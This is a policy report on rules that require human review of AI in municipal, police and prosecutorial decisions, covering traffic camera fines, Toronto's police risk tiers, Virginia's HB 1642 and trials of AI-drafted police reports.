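In September 2026, the aldermen of Centralia, Missouri, unanimously passed an ordinance that lets supervisors decide how far their staff may use AI. Employees who exceed those limits can lose their jobs. Staff must also be able to verify the accuracy of anything that AI generates, KBIA reports. That rule is useful, but it doesn't ensure good judgment. A manager could confirm every fact in an AI-written recommendation to fire a parks worker without considering whether the firing would be fair.

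Under the City of Albuquerque's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, departments define their own "acceptable levels of automation." Letting a library and a police department set different levels is sensible, but a department with a backlog has a reason to accept more automation.

Approval procedures help with errors that repeat across many cases. Lael Keiser, a professor of public affairs at the University of Missouri, told KBIA that a mistake by an AI model "can affect a lot of people really quickly." An official deciding whether to approve an AI system can ask for its error rate, which someone reviewing one case at a time may never see.

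### Police rules

Many police policies on AI call for human judgment without specifying which decisions need it. Lexipol writes policy manuals for public safety agencies. Its template *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2024) tells officers to treat AI content as an "informational tool" and not as a substitute for human judgment or decision-making. The template doesn't mention arrests, searches, charges or the use of force.

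The template's separate list of prohibited uses includes a sole basis test. Officers may not rely on generative AI alone for research, interpretation or analysis of the law or facts in an investigation or a police contact. Unlike the usual sole basis test, this one restricts how officers analyze a case rather than what they decide. Officers also may not use generative AI to "rationalize a law enforcement decision." An officer who searches a car and then asks a chatbot for a legal justification appears to break this rule, while one who asks before the search and also checks the department's manual may have followed it.

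Lexipol advises departments to change the list of prohibited uses only by adding to it. St. Paul, Minnesota, copied the sentence about rationalizing decisions word for word. The St. Paul Police Department's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, in effect since October 2025, adds a general ban on harmful, illegal or unethical uses, but it does not name any police decision that AI may not make.

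Both policies also have broad exclusions. Lexipol's does not apply to AI in facial recognition software, although a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. St. Paul says it doesn't intend to restrict the AI products it already uses, such as license plate readers and drone software. It bases its risk levels on the sensitivity of the data, not on what happens to a suspect, so an officer who asks AI to draw conclusions from public records is working with low-risk data even if the consequences are serious.

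The Toronto Police Services Board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2022), which the board amended in January 2024, is far more specific and has five tiers of risk.

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Has no qualified person to check its output; predicts who will offend; carries out mass surveillance | Police may not adopt it |
| High | Helps identify people for arrest, detention or questioning; links faces to personal information; behaves in ways nobody can fully explain | Board must approve it; police monitor it for 24 months after full deployment |
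| Moderate | The person checking it may have trouble spotting bias or mistakes; learns from existing police data | Board must approve it; police monitor it for 12 months after full deployment |
| Low | Helps with administrative decisions about the public and has none of the features above | Chief informs the board and explains the rating |
| Minimal | Fits none of the other tiers | No advance report to the board |

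The policy is also unusually clear about what the person must do. A "human in the loop" must be qualified, be able to compare the input data with the software's output, and confirm the result before anyone acts on it. Under this rule, the inspector of the porch in Dallas would need the photographs and any repair permit the software had used, not just its summary. The moderate tier allows for the possibility that even a qualified person will miss the software's mistakes. Since nobody can fully explain how a large chatbot reaches its answers, most uses of one would probably fall into the high tier.

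Toronto still doesn't list the decisions that only an officer may make. It treats arrest, detention and questioning as reasons to put a system in the high tier. The lack of a list matters less because the rule against acting without a qualified person applies to any consequential action. If AI helps with a decision that may lead to criminal charges, police must also tell the prosecution that it may have influenced the decision.

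The Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, published principles for AI in 2025, including that systems should be safe and reliable, fair and just, and democratic and accountable. These are standards for choosing and running a system, and they don't assign particular decisions to people.

### State laws

State laws on government AI mostly regulate systems. Texas's SB 1964, passed in 2025, sets extra duties for systems meant to make consequential decisions autonomously or to be a controlling factor in them. It defines these decisions by their effect on a person's access to a government service. Ending a family's housing aid clearly qualifies, but a fine for a sagging porch probably doesn't, because the owner loses money rather than access to a service.

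Dripping Springs, whose policy is also meant to comply with Texas law, must post a notice on its website when AI used on its sites or in its services significantly influences a consequential decision, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Summary* (2025). The notice helps journalists and others who look for it, but someone whose application the city has just refused may never see it. Kentucky's SB 4 (2025) similarly requires state agencies to disclose when they use generative or high-risk AI to make decisions about citizens or businesses.

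New Hampshire's RSA 5-D requires a person in a responsible position to review an AI system's decision or recommendation before a state agency carries it out, if the agency couldn't reverse it afterward. This reversibility test suits an order to demolish a house. It works less well for a month of food aid, because the state can repay the aid later even though the family needed it at the time. Montana's HB 178, passed in 2025, also requires a responsible person to review certain AI decisions and recommendations, and it covers local governments as well as state agencies.

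New York came close to reserving a broad range of state decisions to human judgment. As signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2024, the LOADinG Act barred state agencies from using automated systems without continuing human review for public benefits or other decisions affecting people's rights or safety. Amendments in early 2025 narrowed this restriction and put more emphasis on an inventory of the state's AI systems and on disclosing automated tools for employment decisions.

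Colorado's 2024 AI law was aimed mainly at businesses. As passed, it listed more kinds of consequential decisions than Texas's law, including those about jobs, housing, health care and essential government services. It provided for appeals of adverse decisions, with human review if technically feasible. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start to June 30, 2026.

### Four methods and their gaps

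These rules use four main methods to determine when AI is restricted. Some rules combine methods, so the table sorts each rule by the one it relies on most.

| Method | Rules | Decisions or areas named |
|---|---|---|
| By decision | *Model Municipal Ordinance* | Enforcement, benefits, permits |
| | Heber City | Hiring, firing |
| | Somerville's draft | Housing |
| | Whitewater | None; covers all automated final decisions |
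| By tool | Colorado Springs | Legal and public safety operations |
| | Lexipol and St. Paul | None; ask for "human judgment" |
| By effect | San José and Culver City | None |
| | Boise | Services, permits, benefits, funding, enforcement, employment |
| | Texas | Access to government services |
| | New Hampshire | None; covers irreversible decisions |
| By approval procedure | Palm Desert, San Rafael, Centralia | None; depend on risk ratings or supervisors |
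| | Toronto | Arrest, detention and questioning, as signs of high risk |

To see what each method misses, suppose that a city wants software to help decide which street vendors should lose their permits.

A rule that names permits would stop the software from revoking one by itself. Heber City's rule on hiring and firing wouldn't apply to permits, and a list of decisions will always leave something out. Even a rule that covers the final decision can miss the steps before it. If the software chooses which vendors to inspect, it might send inspectors to one taco truck every week and never to another, and the first truck will collect more violations. An official could then read that truck's whole file, revoke its permit and never learn that the second truck was just as dirty.

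A rule about generative AI would apply if the city used a chatbot to review the vendors' files. The city could avoid the rule by using a simple formula that added up complaints and recommended revoking the permit of any vendor who scored above a set limit, which would leave the vendors no better off. Restricting a tool makes sense when the tool itself causes the problem, as when a chatbot invents a complaint, but it makes less sense when the problem is that nobody considered the vendor's side.

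Rules based on a system's effect apply to both the chatbot and the formula. But someone has to decide in advance what counts as a substantial impact, and that person may work for the department that wants the software. Losing a permit could end one vendor's livelihood and barely matter to another who sells only twice a year. Rules that focus on individuals can also miss small harms to many people, such as a $20 overcharge on every vendor's renewal fee.

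An approval procedure could stop a bad system before it harmed any vendors, because the city manager could ask how often it was wrong and refuse to approve it. After approval, though, the clerk handling a vendor's case might have no duty to look beyond the system's recommendation. Toronto deals with this by requiring a qualified person to confirm each result before anyone acts on it, but its policy covers only the police.

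## Fines, inspections and repairs: traffic, fire and public works departments

New York City's traffic cameras already operate under a rule like Toronto's. The city says an employee checks each violation before a notice goes out, and the cameras have produced enough tickets, including thousands of mistaken ones, to give some idea of how well this check catches errors. Fire and public works departments mostly use software earlier, to choose which buildings to inspect or which streets to repave, so a rule about final decisions rarely applies.

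### From the camera to the fine

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York's buses, mounts AI cameras behind their windshields to catch drivers who double-park or block bus lanes and stops. By July 2026, more than 1,900 buses carried them, according to CBS News' *MTA cracking down on bus lane violators with more camera fines going*. NYC DOT's *New York City Bus Lane Camera Enforcement* (2024), a report by the city's Department of Transportation (DOT), explains most of the process, which has five steps:

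1. A camera films the street from a moving bus, and software detects a vehicle that has stopped where it shouldn't.
2. A second bus has to record the same vehicle in the same place at least five minutes later. Drivers may stop briefly to drop someone off, so one sighting isn't enough.
3. The images, license plate, location and time go to the city, where technicians confirm the violation or reject it.
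4. The vehicle's registered owner gets a notice with a photo and a link to the video. The fine is $50 for a first offense and rises to $250 for a fifth within a year.
5. The owner pays or contests the notice before the city's parking violations bureau. Under state law, an owner who doesn't contest it in time has admitted liability.

Technicians need to know why a car was in the bus lane, because the city lets drivers enter one to make the next right turn, reach a driveway within 200 feet or get out of an ambulance's way. A Los Angeles couple is contesting a $293 bus lane ticket on similar grounds, saying their dashcam video shows them turning into a garage (Silva, 2026, *LA couple fights $293 AI bus lane ticket, says dashcam video proves*).

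In 2022 and 2023, New York's bus-mounted cameras recorded about 500,000 possible violations, and the city issued 229,442 notices. The software may have been right about some of the rest, because technicians also reject a flag when the plate matches no registration record or the vehicle is exempt, like a fire engine, according to reports.jehiah.cz's *MTA Rejected Bus Camera Violations*.

Owners contested about 32,000 of the notices. They won 41% of those cases outright and got the fine reduced in another 8%. Owners who contested notices from the city's fixed cameras, which film from above the street, won about 19% of the time. An owner can win with an excuse that no camera could have recorded, so these figures don't measure the software's error rate. Still, in about 13,000 cases one person approved a notice and another, usually with more information, rejected it.

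### How 3,800 mistaken tickets got through

In 2024, the MTA's bus cameras on two routes wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. More than 870 of them had parked legally. The bus lane on East 79th Street has gaps where drivers may park, and nobody had programmed the system to recognize those gaps. The other 3,000 or so tickets went out during a 60-day period when state law requires warnings instead of fines.

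One driver, George Han, received about ten tickets, three on the same day. Rose (2025) reports in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers who block bus* that he contested them without much success and that the apologies came only after a local television station covered his story. The MTA voided the tickets, refunded drivers who had paid and said it had corrected the settings. DOT declined to explain how its reviewers had missed that hundreds of cars were legally parked.

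Charley Territo, an executive at the cameras' maker, Hayden AI, told Rose that the problem "had nothing to do with the AI" and was "really a configuration issue." He has a point, since the software seems to have recognized parked cars correctly, and the errors were in the map and the calendar. But this may also be why human review failed. A reviewer could have caught the map error by looking closely at the curb, and one driver said the photo on his summons clearly showed him outside the bus lane. The calendar error could not have been caught from any photo, because a street looks the same during a warning period as after it.

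School bus cameras on Long Island led to a much larger error of this kind. State law lets local governments use them only where the school district has agreed. Velásquez and Guion (2026) report in *Class action lawsuit on Hempstead town school bus camera tickets can proceed* that the Town of Hempstead issued about 115,000 tickets in districts that hadn't agreed. The video behind each ticket might still show a driver illegally passing a stopped bus. The drivers' lawyers say the tickets don't indicate whether the bus belonged to a participating district, so drivers have no practical way to raise the problem on appeal. The town keeps 55% of the revenue and the camera company gets the rest, so neither has much reason to look for such errors.

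An appeal can also cancel a ticket without correcting the error that caused it. Post-Journal's *County resident given citations for license plate used by New York City* (2026) describes how Gary Allette, a disabled veteran in western New York, received New York City tickets for a license plate on a city bus. The city dismissed them in June 2026. In August and early September it sent him 13 more, each with a picture of the same bus. A reviewer who compared any of those pictures with the name on the notice should have stopped the ticket from going out.

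The MTA has expanded its program from about 1,000 buses to more than 1,900 since the 2024 mistakes, and new routes still start with a warning period. Its brochure *Moving buses faster* promises drivers the same safeguard as before, that a city employee reviews each violation before the city issues it.

### What the law requires of the reviewer

The New York State Senate's *Owner liability for failure of operator to comply with bus operation-related traffic*, the statute that authorizes the bus cameras, is less direct than that promise. It makes a sworn certificate from a city technician who has inspected the images prima facie evidence of a violation, but it doesn't expressly forbid the city to mail a notice before anyone has inspected them. A city that did so would have no certificate if the owner contested the fine, but most owners don't. The statute also doesn't list what the technician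 must check besides the images, such as the curb map or the date when fines began.

California requires human review more explicitly. Its vehicle code requires an employee qualified to issue parking citations to review bus camera recordings, and its red-light camera law allows cities to deliver only those citations that law enforcement has reviewed and approved. In *Jimenez v. State* (2018), the Florida Supreme Court allowed a city's red-light camera vendor to sort the images first under the city's written guidelines, as long as an officer decided whether there was probable cause for a citation.

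None of these laws does much about the images that never reach the official. In San Francisco, two parking control officers now search through bus footage and issue about 20 citations a day. Under a contract that still needs the approval of the Board of Supervisors, Hayden AI's software would find the likely violations and assemble the evidence. *SFMTA Approves $55 Million AI Camera System to Document Parking, Bus Lane* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the city expects this to raise the total to about 100 a day. Officers would still review every citation. If the same two officers did all the reviewing, each would have nine or ten minutes per case, which is plenty of time to check a map. But they would no longer see the drivers the software didn't flag, so they couldn't tell whether it was missing one neighborhood's violations and catching another's.

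### An illustrative example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a million vehicles pass a city's cameras and 2% are breaking a parking rule. The system catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other vehicles.

| Group | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| In violation | 20,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 19,000 |
| Not in violation | 980,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 4,900 |
| All flags | 23,900 |

About one flag in five is wrong, even though the system correctly clears 99.5% of lawful vehicles. Lawful vehicles outnumber violators by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong flags. The share of wrong flags rises as violations become rarer. If only 0.2% of vehicles were in violation, almost three-quarters of the flags would be wrong.

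At 30 seconds per flag, reviewing all 23,900 takes about 199 hours, or five weeks' work for one employee. If the reviewers catch 60% of the errors and never reject a correct flag, they prevent 2,940 wrongful fines and miss 1,960. About one notice in eleven is still wrong, and at $50 each, drivers would owe $98,000 in wrongful fines.

The review takes about four minutes of staff time for each wrongful fine it prevents, which is surely less time than a driver would need to contest one. That figure assumes reviewers catch 60% of the errors. If they caught only 5%, preventing each wrongful fine would take about 49 minutes. Reviewers might do that badly if most errors came from a wrong date or map that they never checked.

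The workload in New York is far heavier than in the example. NBC New York reports that the city's red light, speed and bus lane cameras together issue more than 40,000 violations a day. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take more than 330 hours a day, or the full-time work of over 40 people. DOT declined to say how many reviewers it has.

In Queensland, Australia, a similar process starts with cameras that photograph drivers to detect phone use and missing seatbelts. In 2024, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the AI made 208.4 million assessments and passed 2.7 million of them to a contractor's staff, who sent about 137,000 on to the state. Two state officials examined each of those, and the state issued about 114,000 fines.

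The contractor's staff therefore dropped about 95% of what the AI sent them, and the officials dropped about 17% of what remained. The AI filters out photos that are unlikely to show an offense, so the 95% is not an error rate in the ordinary sense, and the auditors explain that the many human checks are useful while its accuracy improves. But if Queensland had mailed a fine for every image the AI passed on, it would have sent more than 20 times as many fines as it did. The transport department also compares the AI's results with human assessments every week, which can reveal a pattern of mistakes that no single photo would show.

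### Whether a $50 fine needs a person before the notice

The case for letting the software issue small fines, with a person available on appeal, is that little is at stake or in dispute. The amount is fixed, and the city can refund it. Riders also benefit from enforcement. *Go ACE! Bus Stops Are Clearer Than Ever Thanks To MTA's Bus-Mounted* (Streetsblog New York City, 2026) reports that after the cameras went on, the number of drivers caught blocking bus stops fell by 40% on 50 New York routes, and buses moved 5% faster on average. The cameras may not account for all of the speed gain, since DOT says their effect is hard to separate from that of other improvements on some routes. If reviewers are the bottleneck, every extra check means fewer cameras or slower notices.

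Tickets written by people aren't a high standard to beat, either. New York police officers still write all their civil tickets by hand, and hearing officers threw out 47% of the 98,000 they issued in the last fiscal year, mostly for defects in the ticket or in how the officer served it. Feuerherd (2026), in *As NYPD cracked down on quality-of-life violations, nearly half its 98K civil*, lists common mistakes such as typos, wrong legal codes and illegible handwriting. The city's buildings department, which issues 80% of its summonses electronically, had about 13% dismissed, according to the Chinese-language World Journal's *生活品質違規行為大執法 市警開9.8萬張罰單近半被撤銷*. The gap suggests that software is good at the paperwork, but it is weak evidence of who judges the facts better, because a defective ticket doesn't prove that the person was innocent and the two agencies punish different things.

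Relying on appeals is a problem because most people don't make them. Owners contested only 14% of the notices from New York's bus-mounted cameras in 2022 and 2023. Wrongly fined drivers presumably contest more often than guilty ones, but in the example above, appeals would correct as many errors as the reviewers did only if 60% of wrongly fined drivers contested and won. Many would sensibly pay $50 to avoid losing a morning. Review before the notice puts the burden of checking on the city, which chose the system and collects the fines. The default rule makes that important even when the sum is small, and it is much more important when an automated notice demands thousands of dollars, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

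A person should probably review each case before the notice goes out, at least where a driver who doesn't respond is treated as guilty. The reviewer should check what was happening on the street, including whether the car was turning, whether an ambulance was behind it and whether the sign allowed parking. Software can more reliably look up whether the warning period has ended, whether the school district has joined the program and whether the plate belongs to a city bus. A city that automates these lookups and audits a sample of its notices would catch errors that tired reviewers miss, and would give reviewers more time for the cases that need them.

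### Which buildings to inspect and which calls to answer first

Fire departments have used software to rank buildings for more than a decade. New York's began scoring buildings in the early 2010s with FireCast, which combined dozens of factors to decide where inspectors should go first. Atlanta's fire department relied on tradition and intuition until Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with it to build Firebird, a system they described in 2016. Firebird scored more than 5,000 buildings and, in tests, identified up to 71% of those that later had fires. It also found 6,096 commercial properties that weren't on the department's list but might need inspecting under its own criteria.

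A ranking like this is a decision about people even though it doesn't fine anyone, and it can hurt those at either end of the list. A restaurant near the top will probably collect more citations because inspectors visit it more often. If a shop near the bottom gets no visit, faulty wiring may go unnoticed until it starts a fire that endangers the family living upstairs.

No fire department can inspect every building at once, so a person or a software system has to choose which ones to inspect first. Requiring a fire captain to sign the daily list wouldn't help much, since the captain has no better way of knowing which of 5,000 buildings will burn. People can add more by deciding what the software should predict. A nursing home with few fires might rank low on a list based on predicted fires and high on one based on predicted deaths. The department should also inspect some buildings at random,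 because otherwise it would mostly learn about buildings that the software had already picked. If inspectors find as many hazards in the randomly chosen buildings as in the highly ranked ones, the ranking isn't working.

Emergency calls leave much less time for review. In a randomized trial in Copenhagen, published in 2021, Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues tested software that analyzed live emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who got the alerts recognized 93.1% of the arrests, compared with 90.5% for those who didn't, a difference that could have been due to chance. Alerts that dispatchers can ignore inform their decisions but may not improve them much.

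In dispatch, wrongly withholding an ambulance is usually a much worse mistake than sending one unnecessarily. Unless another patient needs the ambulance, sending it to someone who has only fainted wastes half an hour, but withholding it from someone in cardiac arrest may kill them. A rule could therefore let software raise a call's priority on its own, while only a dispatcher could lower it or refuse help. When every ambulance is busy, though, moving one caller up moves another down, so a dispatcher would still have to watch the whole queue.

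### Blight, potholes and the people who live near them

Dallas's trash-truck cameras raise the same question about code enforcement. An officer's visit can protect the owner of a sound porch from a mistaken citation, but it can't show whether the city scrutinizes every neighborhood equally. KERA News reported that the cameras may target low-income areas. That could happen even if every detection were accurate, because a peeling fence is easier to photograph from the street than a wealthy owner's unpermitted pool house behind a hedge. Poorer owners are also more likely to have put off repairs they can't afford. A city that found this pattern could offer repair grants before fines or stop scoring minor defects, but an official reviewing one porch at a time has no power to make either change.

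Public works departments rate roads, often on a scale from 0 to 100, and use the ratings to help decide which to repair. Cameras on city vehicles can now do much of the rating. How a city collects the data affects which problems it finds. In the early 2010s, Boston tried an app called Street Bump, which used the motion sensors in drivers' phones to report potholes. The researcher Kate Crawford pointed out in 2013 that residents of neighborhoods with fewer smartphones would report fewer potholes. Cameras on garbage trucks largely avoid that problem because the trucks go down nearly every street.

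Even with accurate ratings, a city still has to decide which street to fix first. Suppose one street scores 35 and serves 200 households, while another scores 60 and carries 20,000 cars a day. Fixing the first street, which is in worse condition, favors the households, while fixing the second favors the drivers and may save money if resurfacing now prevents a full rebuild later. This is a choice about whom to favor, but nobody needs to make it separately for every block. The council can debate how much weight to give factors such as condition and traffic in public once a year, and let the software apply those weights. Residents can then see which weights would have to change for their street to be fixed sooner.

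In 2024, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement*, which makes recommendations on tools that monitor compliance or select people and businesses for investigation, inspection or audit. Federal agencies already use such tools. Michael Karanicolas's background report for ACUS (2024) mentions that the Environmental Protection Agency was experimenting with automated targeting of facility inspections.

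The recommendation advises agencies to consider whether a tool will "devolve decisional authority to automated systems" and to train employees to assess its output before relying on it, but it isn't binding and doesn't reserve any decision to a person. It goes further than most city policies on disclosure. It says that when an agency notifies someone of an action taken during an inspection or investigation, the agency should specify whether an algorithmic tool provided a meaningful basis for that action. If a city adopted the same rule, the restaurant owner would learn that a score had led to the citation and could ask what was in it.

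The family above the shop would get no such notice, because the fire department took no action. People like them would benefit more from the parts of the recommendation that call for agencies to list their tools online, describe the data behind them and give the public a way to complain. Road repairs fall outside the recommendation, since a city that leaves a street full of potholes isn't enforcing anything against the people who live there.

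## Charging and other criminal justice decisions: Virginia's statute

A driver who gets a mistaken camera ticket can ask a hearing officer to cancel it. A criminal defendant can fight a charge in court, but judges rarely ask whether the prosecutor should have brought it. Much therefore depends on how carefully the prosecutor reviewed the case before signing the charge, and Virginia has a statute on the subject.

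### What a prosecutor decides

Suppose police in Richmond catch a man leaving a store with a stolen $1,100 coat. Because the coat is worth more than $1,000, a Virginia prosecutor could charge him with grand larceny, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The prosecutor could instead charge him with petit larceny, which carries at most 12 months in jail, offer to drop the case if he completes a treatment program, or decline to prosecute. The choice may depend on how clear the store's video is, whether the man has stolen before and how busy the office is.

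US prosecutors need probable cause to believe that a person committed a crime before charging them, but they generally decide whether to bring charges and which ones. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), a Kentucky prosecutor offered a man accused of forging an $88.30 check a five-year sentence if he pleaded guilty, and threatened to charge him as a habitual criminal if he didn't. The man refused and got life in prison, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the court said that judges are poorly placed to weigh the strength of a case, its value as a deterrent or the government's enforcement priorities.

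Prosecutors may not choose defendants by race. But under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who suspects they did can't get the government's files on the question without credible evidence that prosecutors didn't charge similar people of another race. Prosecutors also generally don't have to give written reasons for a charge. If software had decided the charge, the defendant would have trouble finding out, and more trouble persuading a judge to act.

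### How the Virginia bill changed

Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced HB 1642 in January 2025. He said he wanted to prevent "over-reliance" on AI tools in criminal justice, according to Pope's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session*. The bill went through four versions in under three months.

| Date (2025) | Who proposed the text | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| January 3 | Delegate Hayes | A qualified person "reviews and approves" AI output before anyone uses it in a decision |
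| January 17 | House Courts of Justice Committee | AI is not the "sole basis" for a decision, and a human makes the final one |
| February 12 | Senate Courts of Justice Committee | The official charged with the decision makes it, and not "solely on the basis" of AI output |
| March 24 | Governor Glenn Youngkin | The same official makes it, and not "without the involvement of a human decision-maker" |

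The first version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) was mainly about risk assessments, the scores that some judges see when they set bail or choose a sentence. It listed pretrial release, sentencing, probation and parole. The House committee's substitute added prosecution and adjudication to the list and left out sentencing, perhaps by accident. The Senate committee's substitute restored sentencing and made any AI tool, recommendation or prediction subject to any challenge the law already permits.

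The Virginia General Assembly sent the Senate's wording to Governor Youngkin unchanged. Before he acted on it, Pope's *How should Virginia courtrooms handle artificial intelligence?* (2025) reported that the bill would ensure that no decision rested solely on AI. The law doesn't ensure this, because Youngkin's amendment removed the sole basis test. The National Court Reporters Association, whose members compete with transcription software, had approached his office about the bill, according to The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025). Both chambers accepted his changes on April 2 with no votes against (Plural Policy, *HB 1642*, 2025), and the law took effect on July 1.

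The new wording replaced a limit on how much a decision may depend on AI with a requirement that a person take some part. The official summary for legislators, the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025), calls this substantive change "clarifying language." It also overstates the other change by saying the governor removed the clause on legal challenges. The Code of Virginia still lets people challenge the use of an AI recommendation or prediction, but it no longer lists the use of the tool itself as something they can challenge.

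### A hundred charges in an hour

To compare the effects of each version, suppose a prosecutor's office buys software that reads police files and recommends charges. One afternoon a prosecutor signs 100 of its recommendations in an hour, an average of 36 seconds each. One of them is a grand larceny charge for the man with the coat.

Under Hayes's wording, the signature would count as approval, so the dispute would be over whether 36 seconds is long enough for a review. His draft also required a record of the AI recommendation and of the person's reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it. A defense lawyer who found the same reason, word for word, in 100 files could have shown them to a judge as evidence of inadequate review. But the requirement to record reasons covered only pretrial release, sentencing, probation and parole, so a charging decision needed review and approval but no written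 record.

Under the House wording, a glance at the man's record would give the charge another basis, however little weight the prosecutor gave it. A prosecutor who looked only at the recommendation would break the rule, but probably nobody else would know. The Senate's wording has the same weakness, though it would at least stop an office manager from clearing the queue while the prosecutors were in court.

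The 100 signatures almost certainly satisfy the requirement of "involvement" in the final law, because signing a charge is a kind of involvement. The lawyer's best argument would be that the official must also have "made" the decision. Someone who accepts 100 recommendations in an hour has arguably made one decision, to trust the software. A judge could accept that argument, but the statute doesn't define "made", and the judge would have to examine a charging decision, which courts normally don't do. The statute doesn't require anyone to tell the man that software recommended his charge.

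Youngkin's change has some merit. A sole basis test is easy to satisfy, and it could have led to arguments at every bail hearing where a judge agreed with a risk score. Hasty charging also isn't new, since a prosecutor could just as quickly sign 100 charges proposed by police officers. But a defense lawyer can question an officer in court, and one officer's bad habits don't affect every file in the county.

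The most useful combination of ideas from the four texts would have been the Senate's named official and Hayes's written reasons, both extended to charging decisions. A prosecutor could ask a chatbot to write the reasons too, so an office would also need to track how often its prosecutors reject a recommendation. If they accepted 5,000 in a row, someone should investigate why.

Researchers have already built software that picks charges. In December 2021, the South China Morning Post reported on a system that Chinese scientists had tested with prosecutors in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. Trained on more than 17,000 cases, it could identify eight common crimes from a description of the facts, with a reported accuracy of 97%. At that rate, about three of the 100 charges in the example would be wrong, and the prosecutor would have an hour to find them. One of the eight crimes was "picking quarrels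 and provoking trouble," a vague offense that Chinese authorities have often used against critics. If accuracy was measured by agreement with earlier prosecutors, a high score on that charge could mean that the system would charge critics as they had.

The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reports that the company Mark43 sells U.S. police a tool that summarizes case information for investigators and supervisors. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Stateline, the news service that reported the story, that police will eventually ask AI to name the most likely suspect, and that they and prosecutors will then have to "work backwards" to check the answer.

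Virginia's list names eight stages of a criminal case but leaves out arrest, searches and use-of-force review. A lawyer could argue that an arrest is a decision "related to" prosecution, but its absence from the list weakens that argument. The omission matters because many Virginia cases start when an officer swears out a complaint before a magistrate, and a prosecutor may never take part in minor ones. If facial recognition software wrongly matched the man to the store's video, the statute would clearly apply only once someone had to decide whether to release him.

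### When software writes the police report

AI may shape a charge even if the prosecutor reads every file slowly and never sees an AI recommendation, because software may have written the police report. That report is often the only official account of an incident, as Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*. He expects AI drafting to matter most in misdemeanors and minor felonies, where there is little further investigation.

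The best-studied drafting tool is Draft One, from the body camera maker Axon. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The officer enters the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest. The software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera, and a language model (GPT-4 at the time) turns the transcript and the officer's entries into a narrative, typically including the basis for suspicion or probable cause. Axon says the draft has blanks for the officer to fill in and can contain deliberate errors, to make sure the officer is reading it. The officer then edits and approves the text.

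So the draft is an argument for the charge, based only on sound. The digital rights group EFF (2025) asks what happens when a suspect says "yeah" just to show that he is listening. If an officer was describing the theft of the coat then, the draft might present the word as a confession. The officer can correct that, but the prosecutor, who wasn't there, would have to watch the video to catch it.

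Virginia's statute probably doesn't apply to software that writes narratives of past events. It covers software that generates "recommendations or predictions," and such a narrative is neither, even if it ends with reasons to suspect someone.

In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, made its own rule and told police that it would not accept any narrative written with AI. Criminal Legal News reports that a narrative written with the AI tool Draft One had wrongly placed an officer at a crime scene. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Fairfax County, Virginia, said in Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that police often adopt technology first and leave prosecutors to deal with it in court. He said one of the worst outcomes he could imagine was an officer testifying that the AI wrote the report and the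 officer only signed it.

### What the trials found

The main reason to accept these risks is that officers spend a lot of time on paperwork. Axon's publicity for Draft One quotes a police sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, whose agency spent 82% less time writing reports, according to Police Magazine.

Adams and colleagues tested that kind of claim in Manchester, New Hampshire, in 2024. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then timed 755 reports from the department's records system. The trial was large enough to detect a saving of ten minutes on a report that had typically taken about 55, but there was no significant difference. A second analysis, of 6,084 reports over a full year, gave the same result. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes what the officers said when asked about it afterward. Adams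 told Just Science that about half believed the tool had saved them time.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also hoped Draft One would save time but dropped it after three months. A deputy chief there said that reviewing the drafts had reduced the time saved, according to EFF. This is good news for defendants, since it suggests that officers were reading the drafts. If a later version does save a lot of time, police chiefs should check whether the savings come from better drafts or from less reading.

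Saving time on paperwork could have another drawback. According to a Jotwell review of his article, Ferguson argues that officers think twice about minor arrests because they dread the paperwork. The evidence from Manchester suggests that the paperwork takes as long as ever, so that deterrent should remain.

Trials of the reports' content are less conclusive. In a later experiment by Adams and others, 92 police supervisors, who averaged nearly 22 years' experience of approving reports, evaluated 80 reports without knowing which ones involved AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. According to the ACLU, the difference would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Ratings of overall quality did not differ reliably. The supervisors had not seen the incidents, so they could judge only how accurate the reports seemed. They also rated several qualities,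 so one significant result (p = 0.038) is only moderate evidence.

A department that counts on its sergeants to stop bad drafts should worry more about the finding on approval. The supervisors could identify the AI-assisted reports no better than chance. They also rated those reports lower for completeness, yet approved them as often as the others, about 22% of the time.

British police have tried a different tool, which drafts witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) found that its statements contained small errors and omissions, some details the software had invented, and words that witnesses wouldn't normally use. The tool helped officers who struggled with writing, but experienced officers did better without it. According to the Adams summary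 that the ACLU quotes, it added 18.5 minutes per incident.

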